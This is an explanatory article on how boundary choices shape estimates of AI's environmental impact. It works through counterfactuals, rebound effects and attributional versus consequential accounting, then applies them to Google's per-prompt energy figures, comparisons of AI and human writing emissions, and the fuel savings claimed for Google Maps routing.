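# Boundary choices in AI impact accounting and what they conceal

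## What an impact ledger counts and how its boundary is drawn

An impact assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of what changes because people use an AI system, whether in fuel, money, working hours, greenhouse gas emissions or road deaths. Companies, governments and researchers use these estimates to decide whether a system deserves investment, subsidy or restriction. They usually publish the result as one number, called the headline figure, such as the hours a coding assistant saves or the tonnes of carbon dioxide a routing app avoids.

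A headline impact figure summarizes a ledger of gains and harms. The ledger's boundary is the rule for which activities, people, places and years to include. A routing app, for example, saves fuel for the driver, but it may also send cars down a residential street or tempt people into extra trips, and its servers use electricity. Two analysts can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts on the app if one counts only the effects on the driver and the other includes these wider effects.

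### The counterfactual

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (July 2025 version) describes impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention produced its intended impacts. The word "intended" sets a boundary, so an evaluator who reads the definition strictly could leave out unintended effects, such as extra cars on a residential street.

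"Produced" is the harder word to apply because showing it requires a counterfactual in every assessment, an account of what would have happened over the same period without the AI system. A fuel gauge can measure what drivers burned with the app, but the saving is the difference between that amount and what they would have burned without it. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, gives the example of a system that detects methane leaks. It does some good only if the leaks would otherwise have persisted and someone then repairs them.

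Using last year as the counterfactual is a before-and-after design, which the UK's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates as weak, particularly with a single measurement on each side, because many other things may have changed the result. The counterfactual also has to include what people and organisations would have done without the AI system. The UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), requires "business as usual" to include these actions, since people and organisations keep pursuing their goals. The manual calls outcomes that would have happened anyway deadweight, and counts only the remainder as additional. If an analyst is too pessimistic about business as usual, the proposal looks better than it is, and if the analyst is too optimistic, it looks worse.

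*The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reproduces data centre figures that show how much an estimate of energy savings can depend on the counterfactual. Between 2015 and 2022, the world's data centre workloads rose from 180 million to 800 million, while electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340. Energy per workload therefore fell by 62% to 73%. If all the new workloads would have appeared without these efficiency gains, the 2022 total would have needed about 890 terawatt-hours at 2015 efficiency, so the saving is 550 to 650. If the counterfactual is 2015 consumption, there is no saving, and electricity use rose by 40 to 140 terawatt-hours. The actual effect probably lies between these two results, since some of the new workloads exist only because computing became cheaper.

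### Three layers of impact

Most recent work sorts the ledger's entries using a three-layer framework that Kaack and co-authors published in 2022 for the climate effects of machine learning.

- **Computing.** This is the AI system's own footprint, meaning the resources used and emissions caused by building and running it. It takes in the electricity and water for training a model and for answering requests with it. Mining, chipmaking, data centre construction and electronic waste belong here too.
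- **Application.** This is the immediate effect of one particular use, such as a driver burning less fuel on a trip. Headline figures mostly come from this layer.
- **System.** These are the slower changes in behaviour, prices and institutions that follow once many people use the technology.

Marciniak breaks the computing layer into eight life-cycle stages, from raw materials to waste treatment. The list is long because, with a short one, an operator can move an impact to another stage or place and report the move as an improvement.

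The system layer is the hardest to define. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe its harms as coming mainly from AI's integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and only secondarily from its direct use of resources. Terms vary a good deal between authors. Rottenberg and colleagues use Hilty and Aebischer's older scheme for digital technology in general, which separates direct, enabling and systemic effects. Others number the effects, but not all in the same way. The useful idea behind these labels is the second-order effect, a change in other people's or other sectors' behaviour that follows from using the system.

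Findings about AI's environmental impact vary with the layer studied. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, including 523 on the environment. Of those 523, 58% examined applications and only 11% examined systemic effects. The share reporting a mainly positive impact was 92% among the application studies, 69% among the computing studies and 53% among the systemic ones.

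That gradient doesn't prove that widening the boundary shrinks the benefit. The reviewers coded the overall tone of each study, which doesn't measure the size of an effect. Selection could also account for some of the pattern, because people who study applications tend to pick tools designed to help the environment. The reviewers suspect both selection and narrow boundaries. A little over half of the systemic studies were still positive. The review also found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces emissions-intensive sectors such as fossil fuels.

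### Rebound, displaced activity and offsetting losses

A rebound effect occurs when a saving in cost, time or energy leads to extra use that cancels some or all of the saving. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain's coal consumption rose as engines became more efficient. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes several kinds of rebound.

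Direct rebound happens when efficiency lowers the price of something and people buy more of it. Indirect rebound happens when people spend the savings on something else, as when a driver with a more economical car spends the money saved on a flight. Economy-wide rebound happens when an innovation changes how the whole economy makes and uses goods, and it can be especially large for general-purpose technologies such as electricity or the steam engine. Luccioni and colleagues add time rebound, which depends on what people do with the hours they save. An hour freed by a robot vacuum cleaner does very little harm to the climate if it is spent reading, and more if it is spent on a shopping trip.

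The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for measurement because monitoring a driver's fuel use will detect extra driving but not a flight the driver takes.

Nobody has a good general estimate of how large the rebound from AI is. As evidence of direct rebound, Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million of its graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the hardware had become more efficient. But buyers also wanted more chips because AI models could do more, and that part of the growth isn't rebound. To isolate the rebound, you would need to know how many chips people would have bought if efficiency had not improved, which is the counterfactual problem again.

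The same caution applies to optimistic forecasts. Some researchers expect the burden of training to level off as developers reuse and compress existing models. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that a lower training burden doesn't establish a lower total footprint, because firms put cheaper AI into search engines, office software and devices that previously did without it. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) goes further, arguing that growth effects may fully cancel the efficiency gains, though it doesn't claim that they will. In the Luna Carmeno review, 31% of the systemic studies discuss rebound, or about 18 of the 523 papers reviewed, and the reviewers describe the systemic literature as mostly conceptual.

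Displaced activity is the trip, task, product or service that the AI-supported one replaces or pushes elsewhere. An assessor has to specify it because the saving depends on it. Luccioni and colleagues cite a life-cycle comparison in which one Amazon Kindle caused as much carbon dioxide as 115 printed books. The Kindle therefore reduces emissions for someone who would otherwise have bought 200 paper books and increases them for someone who would have bought 40. The figure of 115 is a break-even value, the size an omitted or uncertain quantity must reach to bring the net benefit to zero. Luccioni and colleagues note that researchers seldom make such direct comparisons for AI tools that replace older products.

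An offsetting loss is a cost that the same system causes and that reduces or reverses the headline figure. Unlike rebound, it can occur without anyone consuming more. If a routing app sends a stream of cars past a school, residents and other motorists are worse off even if the drivers make the same trips as before.

### Sharing out impacts and estimating change

Attributional and consequential assessments of an activity's impacts need different boundaries because they answer different questions. An attributional assessment assigns a share of existing impacts to a product, company or country, while a consequential assessment estimates the changes a decision causes.

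*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) explains what an impact ledger counts and how its boundary is drawn in terms of life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental burden from raw materials to disposal. Its study is attributional and covers the hardware and electricity used in the research, development and training of one speech model, Moshi. It excludes what people later do with the model, good or bad. This boundary is sensible for finding out what it took to make the model, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the world is better off with it.

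Gillenwater (2025), in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting*, prefers the word "allocational" for attributional accounting, which tracks emissions inside a fixed boundary from one year to the next. Consequential accounting compares the same year with and without an action. Its boundary includes every process the action changes, so it can be very wide, but it excludes processes the action leaves unchanged. In Gillenwater's example, a building replaces its oil boiler with a heat pump. The superintendent's drive to work produces the same emissions either way, so the calculation excludes them.

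Confusing the two questions misleads people. *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) describes Scottish whisky distilleries that began burning their leftover grain in place of fossil fuel. Their reported emissions fell, but livestock farmers who had been feeding that grain to their animals now had to buy soy meal, which encourages soy cultivation and contributes to deforestation abroad. The distilleries' inventories were accurate but left out these effects. Brander adds that the distinction between the two questions holds for all social and environmental accounting, so it applies to hours and jobs as well as carbon.

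Suppose a grid gets half its power from wind, at no emissions, and half from gas, at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. An attributional study of a data centre on that grid would use the average, 200 grams. But if the wind turbines are already at full output, gas plants have to meet any extra demand, so a consequential study should use 400 grams. Over a longer period, it should also account for whether the new demand leads someone to build another wind farm or another gas plant.

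This makes AI's footprint difficult to account for. Suppose a city is considering a traffic tool built on a large general-purpose model. The developer has already trained the model and would have done so without the city, so Gillenwater's rule excludes the training and counts only the extra computing. But if every customer reasons this way, nobody counts the training, although customers together are the reason it happened. Attributional shares do add up to the total, which is why Brander wants both methods, each for its own purpose. Neither Brander nor Gillenwater wants the two blended in one number. Brander mentions that UK government guidance for company reporting once gave recycled waste a negative emissions factor for the landfill emissions it avoided. The results matched neither actual emissions nor the change that any decision had caused.

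### The net effect

For the question that headline figures claim to settle, whether using the system makes things better, the sum is consequential:

**Net effect = saving against the counterfactual − footprint − rebound − losses moved elsewhere + benefits left out**

Marciniak gives nearly this formula, subtracting the footprint of the additional digital system and any rebound or leakage from avoided impacts. "Leakage" is the usual name for harmful effects that occur outside the boundary. The last term in the formula above covers omitted benefits, because boundaries exclude good effects as well as bad ones.

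The terms have to share a unit, a period and a counterfactual, and each effect can be counted only once. It is easy to count one twice by mistake. If a trial compares the total fuel use of drivers with and without the app, the result already includes any extra driving during the trial, so subtracting direct rebound would double-count it. If the trial measures fuel per trip, the result leaves out extra trips, and the rebound from them still has to be subtracted.

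In a hypothetical town, drivers burn 100 units of fuel a year. A new AI tool cuts the fuel they need per trip by 10%. Because driving is cheaper and easier, they travel 6% more. The tool's computing uses the equivalent of 1 unit. The tool also pushes traffic onto roads that other people use, and those people burn 5 more units sitting in it.

| Entry added | Change in fuel | Running total | Saving against 100 |
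|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (the counterfactual) | – | 100 | 0 |
| Fuel per trip falls 10% | −10 | 90 | 10 |
| Travel rises 6% | +5.4 | 95.4 | 4.6 |
| Footprint of the tool | +1 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| Traffic pushed onto others | +5 | 101.4 | −1.4 |

Down the table, a saving of 10 becomes a loss of 1.4, although no line corrects an error in the line above it. The tool's maker can truthfully advertise 10% less fuel per trip, and a transport department that counts only the town's own drivers can truthfully report 4.6%.

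The rebound rate is the share of the expected saving that extra use eats up. The extra travel costs 5.4 units out of an expected saving of 10, so the rate is 54%. More generally, if *s* is the proportional saving per trip and *g* the growth in travel, then

$$\text{rebound rate} = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s}$$

Above 100%, the efficiency gain has increased total consumption, which is the outcome Jevons described.

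The break-even growth in travel is the point where the drivers' total fuel is back at 100. Ignoring the other items, that means (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) = 1, so

$$g^{*} = \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 11.1\%$$

With the footprint and the displaced traffic included, drivers can burn only 94 units before the saving is gone, and the break-even growth in travel drops to about 4.4%. The formula also shows why small savings are easily lost. A tool that halves fuel per trip breaks even only when travel doubles, but one that saves 2% breaks even at about 2% growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly fluctuation.

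Calculating a break-even is often more useful than arguing over a point estimate. The tool saves 3.6 units of fuel before displaced traffic is counted, so that traffic must add 3.6 units to cancel the saving. If the estimate of 5 units for displaced traffic could be off by 2 in either direction, we don't know whether the tool saves fuel. An auditor can test any published figure the same way, by adding missing entries one at a time and checking whether the sign changes.

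### Three choices, and the benefits they can hide

In transport, energy and software, arguments about what AI has achieved mostly come down to three boundary choices.

One boundary choice is which sectors to include. A forecast can weigh the emissions AI saves in buildings and transport against those of data centres but leave out oil and gas, where AI may lower the cost of extraction. Emissions that AI adds by making such activities cheaper or more productive are called enabled emissions, and they are counted only if the ledger includes the sector where they occur.

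There are also second-order effects, such as the 6% of extra travel in the example. An assessor who measures one trip, query or task in effect assumes these effects are zero, usually without saying so.

The last choice concerns displaced activities. A ride in a driverless taxi may replace a drive in a private car, a bus journey or a walk, and its impact depends on which one it replaces. AI can also displace a person's work, which may disappear or pass to someone else.

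Headline figures don't always flatter AI, and widening the boundary can improve them. If the tool in the invented town also eased a bottleneck on a motorway outside town and saved drivers there 2 units of fuel, the loss of 1.4 would become a gain of 0.6. The fuel ledger also counts only the fuel used by the extra 6% of travel, not the benefit of the trips. People presumably made those trips because they wanted to, so a ledger in money would have to give them some value.

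Real cases can reverse in the same way. A reader of Brander's article objected that the distillery residues might otherwise have rotted and released methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Brander agreed that with that baseline, burning them would avoid those emissions, and an inventory confined to the distillery would miss this benefit just as it missed the farmers' soy. The same problem arises with AI's electricity supply. Luccioni and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed almost 30% of all corporate power purchase agreements in 2020. These long-term contracts reduce the risk of building renewable plants, and some of the power goes to other users of the grid. An assessment that stops at the data centre's meter counts the electricity demand but not the wind farms these contracts support. Those wind farms count as a benefit only if they would not have been built otherwise.

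## One AI answer: its reported energy use and the human work it is compared with

In August 2025, Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, caused 0.03 grams of greenhouse gas emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. A 100-watt television uses 0.24 Wh in just under nine seconds. The paper also reported that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold and emissions 44-fold in the year to May 2025.

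Elsworth and colleagues work at Google, which has an interest in reporting a low number. They also had power readings from the machines that run Gemini and a count of the prompts, both of which outside researchers have to estimate.

### What Google counted

Earlier measurements mostly covered AI chips running a test, and often nothing else. Google's figure would have been 0.10 Wh if it had used that narrow boundary and counted only the tenth of its data centres that need the least energy per prompt. The wider boundary that Elsworth and colleagues chose makes the reported energy use of their own product 2.4 times as high.

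| Item | In the published figure? | Size per median prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while answering | Yes | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | Yes | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines on standby for busy periods | Yes | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | Yes | 0.02 Wh |
| Manufacture of the computers | In the emissions only | about 0.01 g |
| Training the models, storing data | No | unknown |
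| Internet networks, the user's own device | No | unknown |
| Images and video | No | unknown |

Google excluded networks and users' devices because it doesn't control them, and it left training to future work. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) lists 8,930 tonnes of emissions for training Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, and cites OpenAI's count of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If a model with Llama's training emissions served that many messages for a year, training would add roughly 0.01 grams of emissions to each. If the developer replaced the model every month, training would add about 0.12 grams, four times Google's whole figure.

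The water figure covers cooling at the data centre but leaves out the water that power stations evaporate. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) puts that water at 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour for the United States. At that rate, a 0.24 Wh prompt uses another 0.75 millilitres, which raises the total from five drops to about twenty.

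To find the median, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and moves up the list until it has covered half of all prompts. The published figure is the average for the model where it stops. Elsworth and colleagues preferred this to an overall average because a small share of prompts, such as very long ones, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median fairly describes what a typical user does, but it can't be used to calculate total energy use, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean.

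### Tasks far above the median

Suppose that 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh and the other ten are "reasoning" answers, in which the model generates a long hidden chain of text before it replies. Bahi's (2026) *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, gives 4.7 Wh as the reference value for such an answer. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.69 Wh, nearly three times as high. If the ten prompts are instead tasks for a coding agent, which makes many model calls for each instruction, Bahi's reference value is 150 Wh, and the mean rises to about 15 Wh while the median stays at 0.24 Wh.

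Bahi adjusted the estimates so that they all cover servers, cooling and other overheads. On that basis, a short chat answer uses an estimated 0.34 Wh, an image 1.2 Wh and a short video clip 124 Wh. The evidence is much better for the low figures than for the high ones. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat agree within a factor of 1.8, but nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study, and analysts calculated the coding-agent figure from usage logs.

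Newer company disclosures would settle much of this, but they are scarce. Bahi's search in October 2026 found first-party figures from only Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, all from 2025. OpenAI's figure comes from a single sentence by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who put an average query at 0.34 Wh without saying what that included.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated a year of AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students to model what happens when an organisation relies on a typical per-query energy figure. They drew requests from six kinds of task and added the extra model calls that software agents make on their own. The 10% of requests that used the most electricity accounted for about 60% of the total. Multiplying the typical figure by the number of prompts people typed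 missed 70% of the modelled total at present levels of use, and 93% in a scenario for 2030 with many more agents.

These percentages depend on the mix of tasks, which Garland and Heneghan assumed because universities rarely know their own. The absolute amounts are also small. The 2026 estimate is 17.3 megawatt-hours a year (range 3.1 to 47.1), roughly what four Americans use at home. The 2030 scenario reaches 287 megawatt-hours.

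### What a per-answer figure is good for

Before these measurements, the public relied on a much worse estimate, that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, or ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces this claim to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. A researcher then multiplied this by the energy of a search, which Google had put at 0.3 Wh in a 2009 blog post. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search technology had changed greatly since 2009. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated either the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with Google.

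The claimed energy use was about nine times OpenAI's later figure and twelve times Google's. Google's median may understate the energy many uses take, but it replaced a guess with a measurement whose boundary anyone can inspect.

Per-task numbers also help people decide which AI uses to cut. By Bahi's figures, one short video uses about as much electricity as 365 short chat answers, and one coding-agent task about as much as 440. Someone worried about the footprint of their AI use can ignore the occasional question and focus on videos.

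### Two emissions figures for the same electricity

A company can calculate the emissions from its electricity use in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions rate of the grids that supply its data centres. The market-based method uses the emissions rate of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. A long-term contract with a wind farm that includes certificates for the renewable power lowers the market-based figure, even though the data centre still receives the same mix of power.

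Google's 0.03 grams is market-based. Elsworth and colleagues give both factors for 2024, so anyone can redo the sum.

| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour, 2024 | 94 g | 345 g |
| Electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| The same, plus 0.010 g for hardware | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |
| Fall in electricity emissions per prompt, May 2024 to May 2025 | 47-fold | about 35-fold |

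The location-based figure is almost three times as high. It also fell less over the year, because Google's market-based factor dropped from 135 to 94 grams, largely through clean-energy purchases, while emissions from the grids barely changed.

The gap has since widened. For 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions from purchased energy and 2.8 million tonnes of market-based ones, totals on which Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gives limited assurance. Alphabet's contracts reduce its North American emissions from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million, but its Asia-Pacific emissions only from 2.2 million to 1.9 million. Alphabet nevertheless reports that 100% of its electricity came from renewable sources. It calculates that share by dividing its annual renewable electricity by its annual consumption, both worldwide,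 so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another.

Another weakness, which Alphabet acknowledges in its notes to the figures, is that two customers outside Europe may claim the same clean electricity. When a company claims a wind farm's output, other customers on the grid should exclude it from their own average, but the data for this correction don't exist outside Europe.

Both methods divide up existing emissions, so neither shows how much emissions change when somebody sends a prompt. It would be better to publish both figures. The location-based figure is more useful for following the trend in a company's actual demand on the grid, since buying certificates can't change it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising the rules that define both methods.

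### Less energy per prompt, more energy in total

Google's energy use per prompt fell, but its total electricity use rose. *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports an increase from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, the company's largest ever. *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (Clubic, 2026) gives the growth as 37%, after 27% the year before.

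Whether Google's emissions rose also depends on the boundary. The trade site PPC Land reported that operational emissions fell 2% in 2025 while supply-chain emissions grew 25%. The 2% fall is market-based. Location-based emissions rose from roughly 11 million tonnes in 2024 (31 terawatt-hours at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour) to 15.1 million in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News, in *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*, put the rise in total emissions, including the supply chain, at more than 18% for Google and more than 16% for Amazon. Barrett (2026) reported in November, in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*, that Meta is reconsidering that goal for similar reasons.

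Energy use per prompt can fall 33-fold while total electricity use rises 37%, because typical text prompts are a small part of what Google runs. At 0.24 Wh each, it would take about 490 billion prompts a day to use 43 terawatt-hours in a year, and OpenAI reports 2.5 billion a day for ChatGPT. The rest of the electricity goes to search, video streaming, cloud customers, model training and heavier AI tasks, and the published totals don't show how much each uses.

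Bahi uses a simple conversion to show how a shift in use could matter more than efficiency. If a billion people each use 24 Wh of AI a day, the average demand is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ten short chat answers per person per day would require 0.14 gigawatts. One coding-agent task per person per day would require more than 6 gigawatts, or about 55 terawatt-hours a year, more than Google's entire consumption in 2025.

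The drop in energy per prompt may have caused some of the growth. After a 33-fold drop, the number of prompts has to grow 33-fold before their total energy use returns to its original level. Elsworth and colleagues counted the prompts but didn't publish the count, so nobody outside Google can say whether Gemini has passed that point. Raza and colleagues think the conditions for a rebound effect are in place, with low-energy queries, fast-growing use and rising demand from data centres, but they accept that no one has firmly established cause and effect.

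*Plateau That Never Comes* proposes five tests for sustainability claims of this kind. The tests are whether the claim concerns a total or only a ratio, how much of the system it covers, whether the savings lead to more use, whether the burden has moved elsewhere, and whether any binding limit keeps the total down. The reports of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre operator Equinix fall short on several of these tests. However, the companies don't promise in these reports that totals will fall. They acknowledge rising demand and present efficiency and clean power as the response.

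Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) claims that the company avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in its operations and supply chain in 2025, about three times what Alphabet reports having emitted. The figure comes from a comparison with a hypothetical Google that took none of its efficiency or clean-energy measures, so it is too high if that Google would have done less computing.

### The page a person would have written

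Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) reported in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a person for each page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less for each illustration.

The estimate for the AI side starts with an informal online figure of 0.38 grams of CO2e for a ChatGPT query and adds a share of the training emissions. It assumes that OpenAI retrained the model every month, emitting 552 tonnes each time, and spreads this over 300 million queries. That adds 1.84 grams, for a total of about 2.2.

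On the human side, they started with the average American's emissions, about 15 tonnes a year, and divided them equally among all the hours in the year. They assumed a writing speed of 300 words an hour, said to have been Mark Twain's, and a page of 250 words:

$$\frac{15{,}000\ \text{kg}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \times \frac{250\ \text{words}}{300\ \text{words per hour}} \approx 1.4\ \text{kg}$$

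A writer in India, who emits 1.9 tonnes a year, emits 180 grams per page. Dividing the American writer's 1,400 grams per page by 2.2 grams per query gives a ratio of about 640. The published ratio for ChatGPT is 1,100, which implies that a page takes about 0.6 of a query.

The problem is with the 15 tonnes, which come from heating homes, driving, flying, making goods and so on. The method assigns an equal share to every hour, including the hours when the writer is asleep. If the writer gives the page to ChatGPT and spends the next 50 minutes doing nothing, the house is still heated and the fridge still runs. Nearly all of the 1.4 kilograms is emitted either way, so it cancels out in a consequential comparison, like the superintendent's drive to work in Gillenwater's heat-pump example.

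The method also treats the two sides differently. Tomlinson and colleagues count emissions from the writer's life towards the page, but leave out those from the lives of the engineers who built the AI and the person who types the prompt. They mention that counting the prompter in the same way, for a minute of typing and four seconds of waiting, would add about 30 grams, far more than the AI itself emits. The laptop, by contrast, is actually used for writing, and they estimate its emissions at 27 grams for the time it takes to write a page.

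The table recalculates the comparison for an American writer, using their figures and 2.2 grams for the AI. It assumes that the first draft is good enough.

| What the comparison charges | Person writes | AI writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions for the writer, none for the person prompting | 1,400 g | 2.2 g | AI about 640 times lower |
| Yearly emissions for both | 1,400 g | 32 g | AI about 44 times lower |
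| Only the laptop, which goes off when the page is done | 27 g | 2.8 g | AI about 10 times lower |
| Only the laptop, which stays on for other work | 27 g | 29 g | AI 2.2 g higher |

The last row seems the most realistic for an office worker, who will carry on with something else. In that row the saving of more than a kilogram disappears, but this doesn't show that AI writing is bad for the climate. The 2.2 grams is tiny, and Google's newer measurements suggest it is now too high for a short answer. The row also leaves out the 49 minutes the worker gains, which an account in hours or money should include.

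The ratio in the second row is effectively a comparison of minutes. If the person spends ten minutes checking the AI's page, the AI's advantage falls from 44 times to about four. Tomlinson and colleagues leave out revision because, they argue, both kinds of text need it.

All four rows assume that the person would otherwise have written the page. Much AI text probably replaces no human writing, in which case its whole footprint is additional. Even in the third row, where the AI saves about 24 grams for each page it replaces, roughly nine pages that nobody would otherwise have written would cancel the saving from one replaced page.

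Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They exclude rebound effects, job losses and legal questions from their analysis. They accept that AI can't replace people in every task, and note that the time people gain may have environmental costs. They also imagine a future in which AI tailors every book, film and worksheet to each individual, which would cause far greater emissions.

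Three of them then joined Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use, for a follow-up with more cautious figures. The human side includes only home electricity, or emissions from power generation, rather than a person's entire footprint. The AI side uses Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized open model, and doubles its operational emissions and water use to allow for manufacturing. For a 500-word page, the American's total is 40 to 150 times the AI's, depending on whether the measure is energy, carbon, water or cost. For a worker in India, it is 3.4 to 16 times the AI's.

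Ren and colleagues also defend their method by arguing that an employer is "renting a portion of that person's life" and pays a salary that supports all of it, so environmental accounting should cover all of it too. This is a coherent way to divide existing emissions, but it doesn't produce a single answer. Since the salary supports the whole year, an accountant could just as well divide the 15 tonnes among some 2,000 working hours, which would more than quadruple the writer's emissions per page. The method also doesn't show what would change if AI wrote the page. The worker's personal emissions would continue, in that job or another one, and Ren and colleagues expect a new mixture of human and AI work more than outright replacement.

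They also warn that larger models could reverse the result, especially in India. By their method, a page accounts for about 66 Wh of electricity when an Indian writes it, 850 Wh when an American does, and about 20 Wh when their model does. An agent that used 150 Wh to research and draft the page, as much as Bahi's typical coding task, would use far less than the American writer but more than twice as much as the Indian writer.

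## Fuel-saving routes and smart thermostats: from one user's saving to a total

Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* also estimates that nine of its products saved other people a total of 41 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, roughly three times what the company says it emitted itself. That comparison is between a consequential estimate of the change in customers' emissions and an attributional inventory of Google's own.

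Google can measure the electricity its data centres use, but not the fuel and gas its customers use. For route suggestions, traffic lights and home thermostats, it has to estimate a unit saving (the saving on one trip, at one junction or in one home) and multiply it by the number of trips, junctions or homes.

### Fuel-efficient routes

When a driver asks Google Maps for directions, an AI model predicts how much fuel each route would use. The app recommends the most economical route if it isn't already the fastest and saves a meaningful amount of fuel for a small increase in driving time. Google estimates in *AI for sustainability* that these recommendations avoided over 3 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. The estimate for 2024 was 2.7 million tonnes, according to ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe*.

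To get the total, Google subtracts the fuel used on the recommended routes that people chose from the fuel its model estimates they would have burned on the fastest routes. It then adjusts for the mix of vehicles and for emissions from producing the fuel. Google doesn't have to guess what share of drivers comply, because it counts their choices. It also includes no savings for trips on which the fastest route was already the most economical.

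As its counterfactual, Google assumes that everyone who took a recommended route would otherwise have taken the fastest one. Some would have taken a shorter road or their usual one, so the saving on those trips could be larger or smaller than Google estimates.

The prediction model may also inflate the total. The app recommends a route when the model expects a saving, so it will recommend some routes only because the model has underestimated their fuel use or overestimated the alternative's. Those errors don't average out over millions of trips, and only measurements from real cars would show how much they add to the total. Google acknowledges that nobody has independently verified its data and claims.

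*A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) comes closest to an outside check. It compares the shortest, fastest and most fuel-efficient routes for 44,794 ridesharing trips. The fuel-efficient routes didn't always save much, but they added less than 1% to the distance and less than 2.5% to the time. The fuel figures came from Google's own mapping service, so the comparison doesn't test them independently.

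The totals give odd results when divided by the number of users or trips. Google estimates that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025, saving 2.1 million litres of fuel and 4,000 tonnes of emissions. That is 47 millilitres of fuel and 89 grams of emissions per user that month. But ESG News reports that drivers use the feature on 500 million trips a month. At that rate, saving 2.7 million tonnes a year would mean saving 450 grams per trip, five times what a Brazilian user saved in a month. The 500 million may cover only some countries, which would lower the figure per trip, and trips elsewhere may be longer. Google could resolve this by publishing the average saving per trip next to the total.

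The sum also covers only the drivers who took the recommended routes. It leaves out any losses on the streets those drivers move to, and the benefit to drivers who stay on a jammed road, which gets a little faster with each car that leaves.

Fuel-saving routes are unlikely to cause much extra driving. They take longer than the fastest route, so they don't encourage more trips by saving time. They do make trips cheaper, but saving three tablespoons of fuel a month won't persuade many people to drive more.

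### Quicker journeys and induced traffic

Ordinary navigation saves time by steering drivers around traffic jams, and better-timed traffic lights save time too. People who can get somewhere faster tend to go more often or travel farther, and transport researchers call the result induced traffic.

The best-known estimate comes from the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, who found in 2011 that driving in American cities grows roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes. Phil Goodwin's 1996 review of the evidence is easier to apply to an app because it relates traffic to journey time. Goodwin concluded that a 1% cut in journey time raises traffic by about 0.5% in the short run and by up to 1% in the long run.

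In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City's traffic for Google. They estimated that people using the app's live navigation emit 1.7% less carbon dioxide and spend 6.5% less time travelling. For users whom the app moves off their original route, the estimated savings are 3.4% and 12.5%.

By the break-even formula for extra travel, a 1.7% saving disappears once driving grows by about 1.7%. With journeys 6.5% quicker, driving grows that much if each 1% cut in journey time leads to 0.27% more driving, about half of Goodwin's short-run figure. At Goodwin's figure, driving would rise by 3.3%, and emissions would be about 1.5% higher than without the app.

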